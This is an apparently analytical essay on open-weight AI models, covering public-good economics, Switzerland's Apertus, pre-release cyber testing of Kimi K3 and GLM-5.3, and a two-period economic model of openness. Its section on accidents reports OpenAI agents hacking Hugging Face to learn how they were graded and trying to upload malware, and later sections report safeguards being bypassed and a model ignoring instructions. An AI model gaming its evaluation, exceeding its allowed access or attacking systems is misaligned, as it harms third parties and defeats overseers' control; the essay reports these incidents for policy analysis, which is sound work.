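These cases show that people use open models to build useful things that the market was not supplying. They do not show how often this happens, and they provide little evidence about frontier models. The cassava model, for example, is useful because it is small. Large commercial models also learn many lesser-used languages as a by-product of training on the web, so a gap in the market may later close without anyone trying to fill it.

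### Power in a few firms

Some supporters mainly fear that a handful of companies will control a technology that everyone depends on. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the letter, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that broad participation is "how we avoid catastrophic failure". Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, calls for an open-source "rebel alliance" against Big Tech in *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says the main issue is now who has the power to shape, audit and improve models, rather than access to them.

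In a 2023 paper on what "democratising AI" means, Seger and her co-authors distinguished wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, sharing of its profits and control over decisions about it. Publishing weights widens use considerably, because anyone can offer the model. It widens participation in development somewhat, because outsiders can fine-tune what they download. It moves profits away from the developer, but many of them may go to cloud companies and chip makers. It barely widens control over decisions, since Moonshot's users, for example, have no say in what the company trains next.

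Use of open models is also concentrated. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues (2026) found that activity on their company's site was highly concentrated on a small percentage of models. This is less worrying than the same pattern among closed models would be, because the developer of a popular open model cannot cut its users off. But releasing a model does not redistribute the computing power needed to train new ones. CFG puts about 75% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 5 to 6% in Europe, and whoever owns those machines decides who can train the next large model. Open weights therefore spread control over existing models much more than control over future ones. Nvidia, whose chips most developers need, can support open releases without weakening its own position.

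The letter also argues that openness makes AI safer, because closed systems create single points of failure and defenders need capable models. The section on limiting releases covers this claim, which advocates of limits dispute.

### Three meanings of "public good"

People who call open models a public good may mean any of three things. To economists, a public good is something, such as a lighthouse, that use does not deplete and nobody can be kept from using. In everyday speech, it is something that benefits the public. The phrase can also mean something the state provides.

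Many things fit some of these meanings but not others. A free school lunch is good for the public and provided by the state, but it is not a public good in the economist's sense, because two children cannot eat the same lunch. A published recipe for a nerve agent is a public good in that sense, because any number of people can use it and nobody can withdraw it, but the public would be better off without it. A proof published by a company's mathematicians is also a public good in the economist's sense, though no state provided it.

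The meanings of "public good" often get mixed up. The European Commission's *Europe’s Open-Source AI Landscape* uses the term for the free computing time that the European Union gives to start-ups. The Latvian firm Tilde used some of it to build TildeOpen, a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights). The state provides this computing time and it may well benefit the public, but an hour that Tilde uses is an hour nobody else can have, so an economist would call it an ordinary subsidised good. Mozilla's Māori example doesn't fit the economist's definition either, because it deliberately excludes some people. The broadcaster wrote its licence so that the recordings would stay with the communities that gave them. The project may be excellent for Māori speakers, and the exclusion may be part of the reason.

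If model weights are a public good in the economist's sense, the market is likely to produce the wrong amount of them. That is an argument for public action only if the weights do more good than harm, so their being a public good doesn't by itself show that anyone should publish them.

### Whether weights fit the economist's definition

Model weights are clearly non-rival, which is the first of the two conditions for a public good. Copying the file does not change the original, and one person's use of the model leaves no less of it for others.

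A model becomes non-excludable in practice only once its weights are released, because the developer then has no practical way to keep anyone from using it. A licence can still exclude some users in law, as Kimi K3's revenue gate does. Moonshot probably wouldn't pursue a student who ignored such a clause, but a large cloud company has to advertise what it sells and is easy to sue. The gate therefore works best against the firms that could make the model available to the most people. Permissive licences like MIT and Apache 2.0 have no such gate, and a model released under one is as close to non-excludable as a human product can be.

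But the file is useless without a machine to run it, and machines cost money and can serve only a limited number of people. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" for this reason. They conclude that frontier models are impure public goods, which people need something private to benefit from, or club goods, which many people can share but a provider can withhold from those who don't pay, like subscription television. They compare this to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that readers have to hire a guide to find anything. The books are still a public good, but a reader who can't afford a guide gets little from them.

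How close an open model comes to being a public good depends on its size. A farmer can run a cassava model on a phone, which she probably already owns, but running Kimi K3 takes a rack of specialised chips. Small models are therefore close to pure public goods, while the frontier models at the centre of the dispute are the furthest from it. Competition between hosts narrows the difference. When seven companies sell access to the same model, no single company controls who can use it, and a user who cannot afford the chips can rent a few seconds on somebody else's. That user pays no more than an efficient host's cost of serving the request plus a modest margin.

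### Why markets supply too little

Economists expect private firms to undersupply public goods, and this could happen with models. Suppose a model costs $200 million to train. Half a million organisations would each gain $600 from using it, after running costs, and another half million would each gain $100. The total gain is $350 million, so the model is worth making.

If the developer keeps the model closed and charges everyone the same fee on top of running costs, the most profitable fee is $600. It earns $300 million in fees, $100 million of it profit. The second half million organisations go without and miss out on $50 million of benefit, although letting them use the model would have cost nobody anything extra. If the developer publishes the weights instead, all the organisations use the model and together get the full $350 million of benefit, but the developer recovers none of its costs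 from sales.

Now suppose the first group would gain only $350 each. The total gain would be $225 million, still more than the model costs. A closed developer could collect at most $175 million, so it would not train the model, and neither would an open developer.

| Gain to each organisation in the first group | Total gain to users | Most a closed developer can collect | Result without outside money |
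|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $350 million | $300 million | A closed model that half the organisations go without |
| $350 | $225 million | $175 million | No model |

A government could solve both problems by paying the $200 million and publishing the result. But it would have to estimate the gains in advance, and it would waste money if its estimate was too high. Private firms can also reduce the losses. A closed developer can charge rich customers more than poor ones or offer a free version, which brings back some of the users that a single price shuts out. A company like Nvidia can recover the cost of a free model by selling something else. Markets therefore supply some open models, but the number depends on how much publishers earn from their other products, which has little to do with how much the models are worth to users.

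Mozilla's figures fit this account. It estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in 4% of the revenue. The people who benefit from open models therefore pay very little of the cost of making them. This does not prove that anything is wrong, since low prices are part of what supporters want from openness.

### The argument for public AI

Tan and colleagues go further than most supporters of open models, arguing that open weights alone will neither give everyone access to AI nor last, and that public institutions have to provide the rest.

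Their argument about access starts from how a model differs from ordinary free software. A volunteer with a laptop can download Linux, fix a fault and send the correction back. Hardly anyone can do the same for a large model, because training takes thousands of chips for weeks. Improvement also depends on seeing how people use the model and which answers they reject. A closed developer collects all of that in one place, but users of an open model are scattered over many hosts and private machines, and what they learn about its failures rarely reaches the people who could correct them. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the French AI company Pleias, similarly writes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that there is no open-source AI in the sense in which there is open-source software, and that wanting an alternative to the big companies "does not make it buildable".

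Whether the supply of open models is permanent depends on who makes them. Tan and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face in January 2026, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for the non-profit OLMo 3-7B. People mostly use models that rich companies paid for, and those companies can stop releasing them. The paper cites reports that Llama 4 would be Meta's last open family. Meta has since returned to open weights, so that forecast looks premature, but a supply that one company can end and restart within a year or so is hardly secure.

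They propose what they call public AI, which has four parts. Governments would pay to train, run and improve models. Everyone could use and adapt competitive models. Bodies that answer to the public, such as national laboratories, universities and non-profits, would host and maintain them. Private companies would make commitments on openness and safety, either voluntarily or by law. Some of this already exists. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers examine the internals of large open models on shared machines, and the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, runs public models for free on donated computers.

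The paper answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that Hugging Face, OpenRouter and the commercial hosts already make open models easy to use. Tan and colleagues reply that hosting is temporary and that developers can revoke licences. That is a fair point about Llama, whose licence allows revocation, but a much weaker one about models under MIT or Apache terms, which any new host can offer if an old one closes. The risk with those models is that developers may not release successors openly.

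Another objection is that governments run technology projects badly. The reply cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These were great successes, but no private rival was replacing them with something better every few months. Europe's record with language models is more relevant. The paper acknowledges that many countries used public computers to train models for their own languages, which split resources so finely that no project had enough to reach the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a newer consortium of 20 institutions, has secured more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip used to train models, and a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). The paper calls the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi.

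The best evidence for public support comes from models that link text with images or sound. LAION, a non-profit, trained several of these on public supercomputers in Germany and elsewhere. One of them, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1-8B. But these models are far smaller than a frontier language model, so their popularity does not show that the same approach would work at a hundred times the cost.

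### Apertus, the Swiss public model

Apertus is the clearest test so far of whether a state can supply an open language model. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the means to reconstruct the training data, all under permissive licences. Its makers intend it to be a public good in all three senses.

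Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run for the larger model used about 6 million GPU hours on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, excluding failures and early slowdowns. They estimate that a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost around $18 million, roughly a tenth of what the Takshashila Institution estimates for a frontier open model in 2026. Salaries and earlier experiments would be extra. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* records that the wider initiative, which also supports other projects, has 20 million francs from the body that oversees the federal technical universities,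 plus computing time and outside contributions.

The money paid for a respectable model, but one well short of the best. The technical report compares it with two open-weight models of similar size from 2024, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The figures are average scores in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the score on a single test.

| Area | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
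|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 63.4 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Coding and mathematics | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Reasoning and following instructions | 61.8 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Cultural knowledge | 61.5 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Meta's Llama even knew more about Switzerland, but Apertus was better at translation involving Romansh, the smallest of the country's four national languages. In translating one written variety of Romansh into German, Apertus scored 44.7 on a standard measure of similarity to a human translation, and Llama scored 35.6. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and the text covered more than 1,800 languages.

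Apertus was weaker partly because its developers, on principle, left out web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, and applied those requests to older copies of the pages too. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team built on Apertus, told Swissinfo in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that truly open developers have to give up some data and that performance suffers. Apertus's developers had also not yet given it the extra trial-and-error training that most rivals used to improve at mathematics and code. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

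*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a policy paper, recommends judging public AI projects by whether people choose to use them. By that standard, Apertus has done modestly well. Swissinfo reports over 4 million downloads in its first year, but the project's community manager knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. AI Singapore chose it because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it and decided it was not ready for clients, mainly because its answers did not stick closely enough to the sources.

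The team is also trying to address the lack of user feedback that Tan and colleagues describe. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the team agreed with Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo, to receive comments that users volunteer. Apertus will get this information only from people who agree to share it, while a closed developer gets it from everyone who uses its service.

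Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, the same day as the American letter. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement by the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A model like this can serve researchers who need to see the training data and offices that need private translation. It cannot put much pressure on the price of the best closed models, or let outsiders study what the most capable systems do. For these reasons, Konwinski wants a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. But the letter's signatories advise organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. If most of the public benefit comes from that everyday work, much of the benefit would remain even if the newest and largest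 models stayed closed for a while.

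## The case for limiting open releases at the frontier

The case for limits starts from the fact that once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot keep anyone from using them, including criminals and hostile governments. The same fact makes the weights a public good. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he wants every sufficiently capable model to go through mandatory safety testing before release.

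A company that sells access to a closed model can screen requests and bar customers who misuse it, but it permanently gives up those powers if it publishes the weights. Models are also getting better at tasks that can do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Supporters of limits therefore argue that, at some level of capability, publishing a model would do more harm than good, even if most of the people who downloaded it used it well.

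Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. People disagree about how well companies that keep their weights closed use their controls, how close today's models are to a dangerous level of capability, and how much a release adds to existing dangers.

### Control before and after release

Anthropic automatically checks requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can shut down accounts, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains. When it discovers a new kind of misuse, it can tighten the checks for every customer at once. None of this works on a downloaded model. The developer cannot see users' requests, so it may never learn that someone has used its model in an attack.

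The only protection released with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can train that away. Some models rarely refuse such requests in the first place. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

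A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it has to judge the model's risks correctly before release, including risks from uses that people may discover long afterward.

This reasoning holds whatever the developer's motive or nationality. A company that wants to win customers, a company that wants to sell more chips and a laboratory that believes in open science all give attackers the same access to the model's weights. Motive matters only indirectly, because a company that hopes to earn foreign customers' trust may take more care before it publishes. Amodei wrote that open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones whether they come from China or anywhere else.

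### Accidents inside closed companies

Keeping a model closed does not make it safe. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have carried out attacks even though nobody had downloaded their weights. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which hundreds of agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In another incident, OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software.

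In a reply to Amodei, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, concluded from the Hugging Face incident that open-weight models are the mildest of AI's risks, though he believes AI may soon be very dangerous. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier company, while its staff are testing a new model or through some mistake they make with it. The leading companies do have stronger models than anyone has released, which supports his view.

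His argument is a good reason to supervise closed developers but a weak one to publish weights. An accident inside OpenAI and a criminal's use of a downloaded model are separate dangers, and tolerating one does not reduce the other. OpenAI also held the weights of the model behind its agents, so it could retrain that model or switch it off.

### What testers found in Kimi K3

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its unveiling and the release of its weights. They published their results on 23 July 2026 as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

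They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. The other is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
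| Exploits that reached the most severe outcome, of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 24% and reached only step 11 of the network attack on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

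UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through it. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do without them, which is more than an ordinary customer could get from a closed model.

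Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had warned against a world dominated by open weights, judged that K3 added little danger for now. These results support his judgment. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after K3's unveiling, and it replaced K3 as the strongest open model at hacking.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the company's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

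On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April because of its skill at hacking, and found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it added that defenders could benefit too.

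The bypass rates matter less to the case against open release than they might seem to, because an attacker with the weights could have retrained GLM-5.3 even if it had resisted every attempt in Anthropic's tests. The rates show that attackers could get past its safeguards without retraining it. Claude's perfect record covers only the attacks that the team tried.

Other testers agree that the model is unusually capable. Irregular, an AI security firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

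Epoch AI tried something closer to a real attack. Software makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, and in the meantime attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which the team gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything, and cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12.

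The $1,000 covers only one attack. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, so an amateur could not have repeated the result from scratch for $1,000. The team spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the team reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

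No company hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked exactly like a real attacker's. The hosts could have screened these requests, so part of the danger came from careless hosting, which they could correct without anyone restricting the weights. But an attacker turned away by every host could still run the model privately. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, and needs far less hardware.

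### Added risk

Many supporters of open models accept that attackers will use them, but argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds, meaning the harm that follows it minus the harm that would have happened anyway. Attackers already have older open models, ordinary hacking tools and skilled people to hire, and they sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models.

In earlier work, Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built 8 working exploits on its own. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it produced 8 complete attacks. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when the researchers turned off the models' safeguards. The ability therefore existed before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and the release changed who could use it. The Firefox results cannot be used to rank the two models, because Anthropic counted individual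 fixes, Epoch AI counted whole releases, and the two teams sought different kinds of exploit.

Nathan Lambert proposed judging the warnings by what happened next. Early in the autumn he wrote that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been out for over a month, had reached the level people feared in Mythos, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive work ahead. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, since an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get a user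 to visit the page that contains it.

Neither the quiet weeks nor Black October is conclusive. Attackers seldom announce which model they used, and victims can take months to notice a break-in. A surge in reported flaws may also be partly good news, because defenders report flaws to fix them. The organisations with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues.

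Added risk is the right standard, but it is easy to misapply. If testers compare each new model only with the last one released, every step can look small. K3's 32% on ExploitBench was a modest advance on GLM-5.2's 24%, but enough advances of that size will reach a dangerous level. A fixed limit on capability could be too strict, blocking a model that adds no risk because an equally capable one is already public. It would be better to compare what happens if developers keep publishing at each new level with what happens if they pause at the current one. That comparison is much harder, because it depends on what other developers would do and how quickly defenders would use the extra time.

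### Tools for defenders

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need capable models too, and the attack on Hugging Face by a closed model is a good example. The company could not use Anthropic's newest Claude models in its response because of government restrictions on AI for cybersecurity. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, as The Stack reported.

Advocates of limits can answer that developers should give their strongest models only to trusted defenders. Anthropic did this with Mythos through its Project Glasswing programme, and the 10,000 flaws are evidence that it works. But somebody has to decide whom to trust, and Hugging Face's experience shows that such rules can shut out a defender during an emergency. Small organisations, which are less likely to be on a list of trusted defenders, would probably depend most on open models.

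Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The answer probably differs between fields. In software, discovering a flaw can help both attackers and defenders, and a repair can reach millions of users within days. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Faster updates reduce the danger from every capable model, open or closed, but do little for machines whose owners never update them. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

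Biology worries Amodei more. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a virus able to cause a pandemic, while a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right about that imbalance, biology offers the strongest grounds for limits, but the public evidence is thinner than it is for hacking. The assessments of K3 and GLM-5.3 described above measured only hacking. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on biology tasks, but doing well on a test doesn't show that a model could help someone make a virus.

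### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's interest

Critics have accused Amodei of wanting to ban open models, but he said on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his statement, he argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

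His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain military dominance or repress its own people. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model.

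To prevent misuse, he calls for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment meaning whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing should settle whether open models are riskier, and that the tests would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He thinks China's participation is possible at least for biological weapons, since preventing them is in its interest too.

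Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from much of this, since chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. In its report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic also compares a competitor's product with its own and finds its own safer.

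Most of the argument holds without relying on Anthropic's word. Published weights cannot be recalled. Government testers, Irregular and Epoch AI all found that open models could carry out serious attacks in tests, and Z.ai was worried enough to delay its own release. The exact bypass rates and the comparison with Claude do rely on Anthropic's word, as does the claim that GLM-5.3 "significantly" helps malicious actors. That claim is a judgement about effects outside the laboratory, and no test has yet confirmed it.

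### Testing before release

A rule can apply equally to open and closed models and still affect them very differently. If testers switch off all safeguards and measure ability alone, as UK AISI and CAISI did, the leading closed models look more dangerous than K3. If they measure what a malicious customer could get from each model, a closed model with good filters may pass, while an open model of the same ability fails because users can remove its safeguards. Requiring the second kind of test and banning models that fail it could end open releases at the frontier without any law against them. Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to a model that fails, and much of the dispute depends on that.

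The assessment of K3 shows that outsiders can test a model quickly. It came out four days before the weights did, although K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two bodies could run. It was only a warning, since neither government could have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing the weights. CAISI and Anthropic published their findings on GLM-5.3 after its weights were already public. The American government has since moved towards a testing framework of its own.

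### Holding weights back

Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 is the best-known example of a compromise between publishing immediately and not publishing. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model, and Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety publicly as its reason for a delay. The delay was also a quick change in practice for Z.ai, which had published no hacking test results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's assessment of that model.

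Publishing the weights made that reservation largely unenforceable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models that are best at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai had also promised to strengthen its safeguards during the delay, but a month later Anthropic's researchers were getting past them most of the time. The lasting benefit of such a delay is therefore whatever defenders repair before it ends, and two weeks gives them little time.

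How long a developer should wait before publishing a model depends on how bad the worst case could be. Suppose a model would bring its users $10 million of benefit a month until something better replaces it in two years, but has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Publishing immediately brings $240 million of benefit and $100 million of expected harm, a net gain of $140 million. If three months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting is better. It costs $30 million of benefit, but the developer then publishes only if the model is safe, so the expected gain is nine-tenths of $210 million, or $189 million.

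If the possible harm were only $300 million, publishing immediately would leave $210 million, and waiting would be a mistake. Publishing immediately and waiting are equally good when the possible harm is $510 million. Real tests miss some dangers, which makes waiting less valuable than in this example, but defenders make repairs in the meantime, which makes it more valuable. A closed developer faces an easier choice because it can launch its model immediately and withdraw it if trouble appears.

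Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. This unplanned lag already gives defenders time to find flaws using the stronger closed models, if the developers give them access. Requiring open developers to wait some months before release would extend this head start, but researchers and small firms would also have to wait. A developer that waited alone would lose users to one that did not.

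### Building safer open models

A developer could also try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so that an attacker gains little by removing its safeguards. The developer could leave the relevant material out of the training data, or train the model so that the ability sits in a separate part of the weights and then withhold that part. Amodei describes research by Anthropic and AE Studio on the second method, called "modular training," as promising.

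Whether this works depends on how cleanly an ability can be separated from the rest. Most users would never miss detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Finding flaws in software is much closer to ordinary programming, and people who defend networks need to do it too, so a model without that skill would be less useful to them. But Z.ai chose to give GLM-5.3 extra practice at finding flaws, and a developer could leave that training out of the version it publishes. Determined users might train the ability back in, but the protection would still be worth having if that took more data, skill and computing power than most attackers have, or if it cost them more than using another model.

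## What economic models say about when openness pays

The earlier price example showed why a trailing developer loses little by releasing weights, but it covered only a single sale. A developer that hopes to sell to the same customer again also has to consider how openness now will affect the customer's later choice. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses this problem with a two-period theory. In it, a developer may open its model fully because it expects to lose the customer, or restrict it because it hopes to keep the customer.

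### A customer who may leave

In the first period, only one developer, the incumbent, supplies an AI model. An independent company, such as the maker of a coding assistant, pays to use the model and adapts it for its own users. In the second period, a second developer, the entrant, offers another model, and the company can switch to it.

In the first period, the incumbent sets a fee per unit of use, w₁, which can be high or low, and a degree of openness, η₁, between zero and some maximum. Openness here covers anything that makes the incumbent's AI model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. The incumbent charges for access however open the model is, much as Alibaba publishes Qwen models and also charges companies to run them on its cloud.

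The app maker decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. For simplicity, the units are such that effort, the quality of the app and the amount people use it are all the same number. The app maker earns θ for each unit of use, and adapting the model in the first period costs it

C₁ = cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

where c is a constant that sets how expensive adaptation is. Because effort is squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Openness divides the cost. The app maker's profit is (θ − w₁)Q₁ − C₁, which is highest when

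Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both lead to more adaptation and more use.

In the second period, the cost depends on whether the app maker stays or switches:

Cost of staying = cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

Cost of switching = cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Q₂ is second-period effort, and η₂ is the second-period openness of whichever model the app maker uses. The number k measures how much the app maker learns from use. By working with the incumbent's model, the app maker's staff learn where it fails and how to get the best from it, but this knowledge helps only if they stay with the incumbent. What the incumbent published in the first period helps them if they switch, because they can reuse public tools. For example, one of DeepSeek's smaller models builds on a Qwen model and shares its architecture, and the same training software supports both.

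Both developers choose maximum openness in the second period, since there is no third period in which it could cost them a customer. Xu and colleagues assume that the entrant charges the low fee, and they study cases in which the incumbent has to match it to keep the customer. With equal fees and equal η₂, the app maker stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The know-how it would lose by switching must be worth at least as much as the public material it could take along.

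### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The incumbent's problem comes down to three strategies:

- **Harvest:** It charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer go in the second period.
- **Defend:** It charges the high fee but restricts openness to the most that will still keep the customer.
- **Dominate:** It charges the low fee, which encourages use and builds up know-how, so it can be more open than under Defend and still keep the customer.

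In one of the paper's examples, the app maker earns θ = 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5. If k is 0.21, first-period use under Harvest is 2.5 × 2.5 / 2, or 3.125, and the incumbent earns 7.81 in total at 2.5 per unit. The customer then leaves because its know-how is worth 0.21 × 3.125, or 0.66, which is less than the public material's value of 1.5.

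The incumbent has to cut openness to 0.36 to keep the customer at the high fee. Adaptation then costs more, so first-period use drops to 1.69 and brings in 4.24. But the customer stays, and second-period use of 7.63 at the low fee brings in 3.81. The total of 8.05 makes Defend slightly better than Harvest. Under Dominate, the incumbent could raise openness to 0.90, and use would rise to 4.27 in the first period and 10.66 in the second, but at 0.5 a unit it would earn only 7.46.

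The same calculation for weaker and stronger learning gives different winners.

| Strength of learning, k | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness the incumbent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.81 | 7.31 | 5.94 | 1.50 (Harvest) |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | 8.05 | 7.46 | 0.36 (Defend) |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 (Dominate) |

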